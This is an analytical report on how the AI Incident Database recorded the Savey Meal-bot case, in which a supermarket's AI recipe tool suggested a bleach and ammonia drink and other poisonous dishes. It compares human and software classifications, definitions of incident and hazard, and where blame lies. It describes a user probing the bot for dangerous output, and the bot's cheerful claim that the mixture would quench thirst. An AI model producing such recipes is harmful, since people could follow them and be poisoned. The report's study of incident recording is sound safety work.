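Savey Meal-bot went offline in 2025, but its recipe for a bleach drink is still listed as Incident 594 in the AI Incident Database. The entry has one set of labels by a human annotator, who treated the case as misuse by the people who typed in the poisons, and another generated by software, which identifies the AI as the cause.

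### How a news story becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation's shared records of accidents and close calls. The database's paper *Defining an “AI Incident”* credits those records with much of the improvement in airline safety, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI developers who can look up earlier failures should likewise repeat fewer of them. The database held more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, and more than 1,200 a year later, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025).

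*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors create entries. After somebody submits a news story or other document, an editor checks that it describes a specific event, that an AI system helped to cause the event, and that the event led to harm or near harm. If the database already covers the event, the editor adds the story to the existing entry as a further report. Otherwise the editor creates a new incident, writes a title and a short description, and fills in the date, the developer, the deployer and the people harmed. Editors record what the sources allege and don't rule on every factual claim.

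Atherton edited Incident 594. The current guide dates from October 2026, so he may have worked to different rules when he wrote the entry.

### The entry, field by field

The AI Incident Database's entry *AI Meal Planner Suggests Hazardous Chlorine Gas Recipe* has one report attached, the Guardian's article. According to the entry's description, which is fair to both sides, the tool "inadvertently suggested dangerous recipes" when users entered household items that weren't food.

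The incident date in the AI Incident Database is 10 August 2023, six days after Hehir's post. The database's copy of the Guardian article doesn't include the date of the post, so the editor probably used the article's publication date, 10 August. Atherton and McGregor now call that a last resort and prefer the date of the event. The editor could have found it in other coverage, such as Fox News's, which dated the post to 4 August.

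Relying on one article also explains the wrong gas in the title. Newshub and Ars Technica had both written about chloramines, and attaching the Ars Technica story would have let editors correct both the gas and the date.

The database lists Pak'nSave as both developer (whoever built or supplied the AI technology) and deployer (whoever put it to use). OpenAI very probably supplied the language model, which would make it a developer too, and the advertising agency FCB may have built part of the tool. But the Guardian reported that Pak'nSave created the app, without mentioning OpenAI, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess at a developer the source doesn't name. Leaving OpenAI out was therefore reasonable based on that article, but anyone who looks up incidents tagged with OpenAI will miss this one.

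The entry lists "potential users of the Savey Meal-bot" as the people harmed. The website inserts this phrase into a standard sentence, which then reads as a claim that the system "harmed" people who had not necessarily used it. The editor presumably meant people who were nearly harmed, whom the field also covers.

### The two classifications

The human annotation comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which annotated nearly 300 incidents in the AI Incident Database between June 2022 and June 2024, and then stopped. Two annotators classified each case independently and colleagues reviewed their work, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*. CSET counts a case as AI harm only if somebody or something was harmed and the harm is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour.

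An annotator following this scheme has to trace how the system could lead to an injury. For the Meal-bot, the annotator wrote that people "would have to intentionally put inedible ingredients into the AI" and called the case "an example of AI misuse".

That remark is a free-text note on the level of tangible harm, which CSET defines as harm that people can observe and verify. Because the note isn't a category, nobody can find it by filtering. When asked whether a "special interest intangible harm" had occurred, the annotator also answered "yes" and explained that people *could* misuse the tool to get harmful content. But the question was about harm that had already occurred, so the answer makes sense only if receiving the recipe was itself a harm.

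The software used a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. The AI Incident Database credits Simon Mylius with the work behind these automatic labels. One question in the scheme is who or what "is presented as the main cause of the risk". The definition of "AI" includes generating harmful content, which the Meal-bot did, but the definition of "Human" includes "improper use of AI systems", which is how the CSET annotator saw the same event. Because of the words "is presented as", the answer depends on how somebody tells the story, and the Guardian's article opens with an app that recommends poisonous dishes to customers.

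Another question is whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, but it doesn't specify whose goal. Pak'nSave wanted to use up leftovers and didn't intend the bleach drink, but Hehir was testing whether the tool would write something dangerous, and it did.

| | CSET annotation | MIT labels |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigned it | A human annotator | Software |
| Cause | People who deliberately entered inedible items | AI |
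| Intent | Deliberate, on the user's side | Unintentional |
| Type of harm | Intangible harm: "yes" | False or misleading information |

The label "false or misleading information" is defensible, because the bot claimed that a mixture of bleach and ammonia would "quench your thirst". "Exposure to toxic content" looks like a better fit, since the MIT scheme uses it for unsafe content, including advice. "Lack of capability or robustness" would also have worked. The scheme's three subdomains for malicious actors and misuse cover influence campaigns and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud. None of them describes a man testing a recipe tool, so the case would have been hard to record there even if the software had produced the same judgment as CSET.

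The MIT labels put the case among the 699 incidents caused by AI and the 109 in the misinformation domain, but not among the 283 under malicious actors and misuse. A researcher using those totals would count it as evidence that AI systems mislead people, while one who read CSET's notes would count it as evidence that people abuse them. Moving this one case would change the misinformation total by less than 1%, but the software may have labelled similar stories the same way.

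Even if every case were labelled correctly, the totals would not show how often accidents happen. Hoffmann points out that the database relies on journalism and so contains too many attention-grabbing cases. A supermarket's meal bot recommending a recipe with bleach is a good example.

### Whether it was an incident at all

No injury has come to light, but an incident doesn't always require one. In aviation, a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out counts as an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the AI Incident Database's short definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated".

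Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm only if the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone, and something outside the system interrupted it. For example, a worker might cut the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. Nobody had to interrupt Hehir, because he never intended to mix the drink. Under the guide, a chatbot's wrong answer is usually an "issue" or a product error if nobody relies on it. The database defines an issue as a harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

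Under the 2026 guide, Incident 594 would probably be classified as an issue, because the guide requires an event. The tool was open to the public while it was writing these recipes, and a less careful person might have followed one, but that shows only a risk. Editors may still set aside the guide's rules, which are defaults.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines its terms more clearly. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident leads directly or indirectly to actual harm, such as an injury, while an AI hazard "could plausibly lead" to an incident. The bleach recipe fits the definition of a hazard well. The OECD published these definitions in May 2024, after the story broke.

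*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a looser definition, under which the bleach recipe arguably qualifies as an incident. It counts near misses as incidents and defines them as events that could have caused harm but didn't, without requiring that anything outside the system intervened. According to the paper, no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

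No entry for Savey Meal-bot has turned up in the OECD's monitor or in the AIAAIC repository, another public collection of AI incidents. The nearest match is the OECD's *AI Recipe Generators Pose Health Risks with Dangerous Outputs* (2024), which describes a recipe combining bleach and ammonia. The entry attributes the problem to recipe generators in devices from Apple, Samsung and Google and does not name Pak'nSave. The recipe could be a garbled version of Hehir's, but nothing in the entry proves a connection.

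That entry also shows how easily the OECD's terms "incident" and "hazard" get mixed up. The monitor uses language models to sort news stories, and the AI-generated explanation for this one classifies it as an incident on the grounds that a recipe which "could cause" deadly gas is "a direct harm to health". Under the OECD's definition, a recipe that could cause harm is a hazard until it hurts somebody. The monitor's pages carry a notice that their contents are not the OECD's official views.

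### Who was to blame

Foodstuffs blamed a small minority of users, with some justification. Those users had broken its terms by typing in the poisons themselves, and entries such as human flesh were obviously jokes. Even Hehir told Newshub, "You can't be too harsh on Pak'nSave for it".

The Grocer also described people who entered ant poison as "up to mischief". It compared the case with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into posting abuse in 2016. But Tay's posts were public, while the Meal-bot returned each recipe only to the person who requested it. Hehir and the others put nobody else at risk unless a reader copied the recipe.

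Hoffmann, who also works at CSET, defines "misuse" more strictly than the centre's annotator did, as using an AI system to do harm against its developer's intentions. By this definition Hehir didn't misuse the tool. He went against Pak'nSave's intentions, but he was checking for a safety problem and then told people about it.

Hoffmann also describes a middle ground between deliberate harm and accident, where companies fail to consider a product's effects or disregard harm that was easy to foresee. Classifying the case as a design failure places Pak'nSave in this middle ground, closer to carelessness than to recklessness. Its ban on non-food items suggests that it had foreseen the general problem, and the error message of 10 August suggests that a check was feasible.

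The Decoder called for "comprehensive red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail before its public release. The Thames staff had only made ordinary meals, but a few employees could have tested the recipe tool by spending an afternoon entering household cleaning products as ingredients.

Red teaming has limits. Hoffmann notes that developers struggle to foresee every misuse, and that safeguards often make a product worse for honest users. A filter against phishing emails, for instance, may also block legitimate ones. Neither problem excuses the bleach recipe, because bleach is one of the first things a tester would try, and rejecting it would make the app no less useful to honest cooks.

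Gizmodo went further and asked why the company had released the bot at all, given its disclaimers. That criticism seems too harsh for a tool whose output was mostly harmless. Pak'nSave could have launched it with the fixed ingredient list it adopted in August.

OpenAI may share some of the responsibility. ChatGPT, apparently using the same model, refused the same three ingredients, so OpenAI had a working safeguard in its own product that did not protect Pak'nSave's customers. It is unknown how much of that safeguard OpenAI offered to businesses, or whether Pak'nSave declined anything it was offered.

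The misuse argument is weakest for people who don't know what they are typing. Suppose a customer took "recipe" to include cleaning products and entered vinegar, baking soda and bleach, hoping for a bathroom spray. They would have broken the terms by mistake. If the tool had answered as it answered Hehir, following the instructions would have produced actual chlorine gas, because vinegar is an acid. Such customers were probably rare, since few people would consult a supermarket's recipe page about cleaning.

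A child could have copied names off bottles as a game and clicked through the age confirmation, breaking a rule without understanding the danger behind it. The cheerful tone of the recipes would have made things worse.

There is no confirmed example of either kind of user, but safeguards are meant to protect them, and calling the case misuse leaves them out. Hehir and his imitators did break the rules, and nobody was hurt largely because they knew about the poisons. Pak'nSave could not count on every customer knowing. Design failure therefore describes the case better than misuse does, even though the known examples all came from people trying to provoke the failure.

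### Later retellings

Searches for this report found no academic paper, teaching material or policy document that discusses the case in detail, although a wider search might find some. The MIT data does include it in its totals, and it may be among the more than 200 CSET-reviewed cases from which Hoffmann derived her categories of harm.

The Museum of Failure has a full exhibit on the Meal-bot, which correctly reports that Hehir typed in the ingredients and that a fixed list later replaced the text box. The exhibit repeats the mistake of calling the gas chlorine, although the SBS article it links to names the right gas. It also treats the on-screen warning as a later addition, which is probably at least partly wrong. Its explanation that AI "doesn't actually know what food is" doesn't fit well with the fact that ChatGPT refused the same ingredients.

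In October 2026, Schulz mentioned the Meal-bot in his article about Pak'nSave's salty chicken. Citing the Guardian, he wrote that it had suggested ant-poison and glue sandwiches, but he left out that users had entered the poison. A reader who knew the story only from his article could easily think the tool had added the poison itself.
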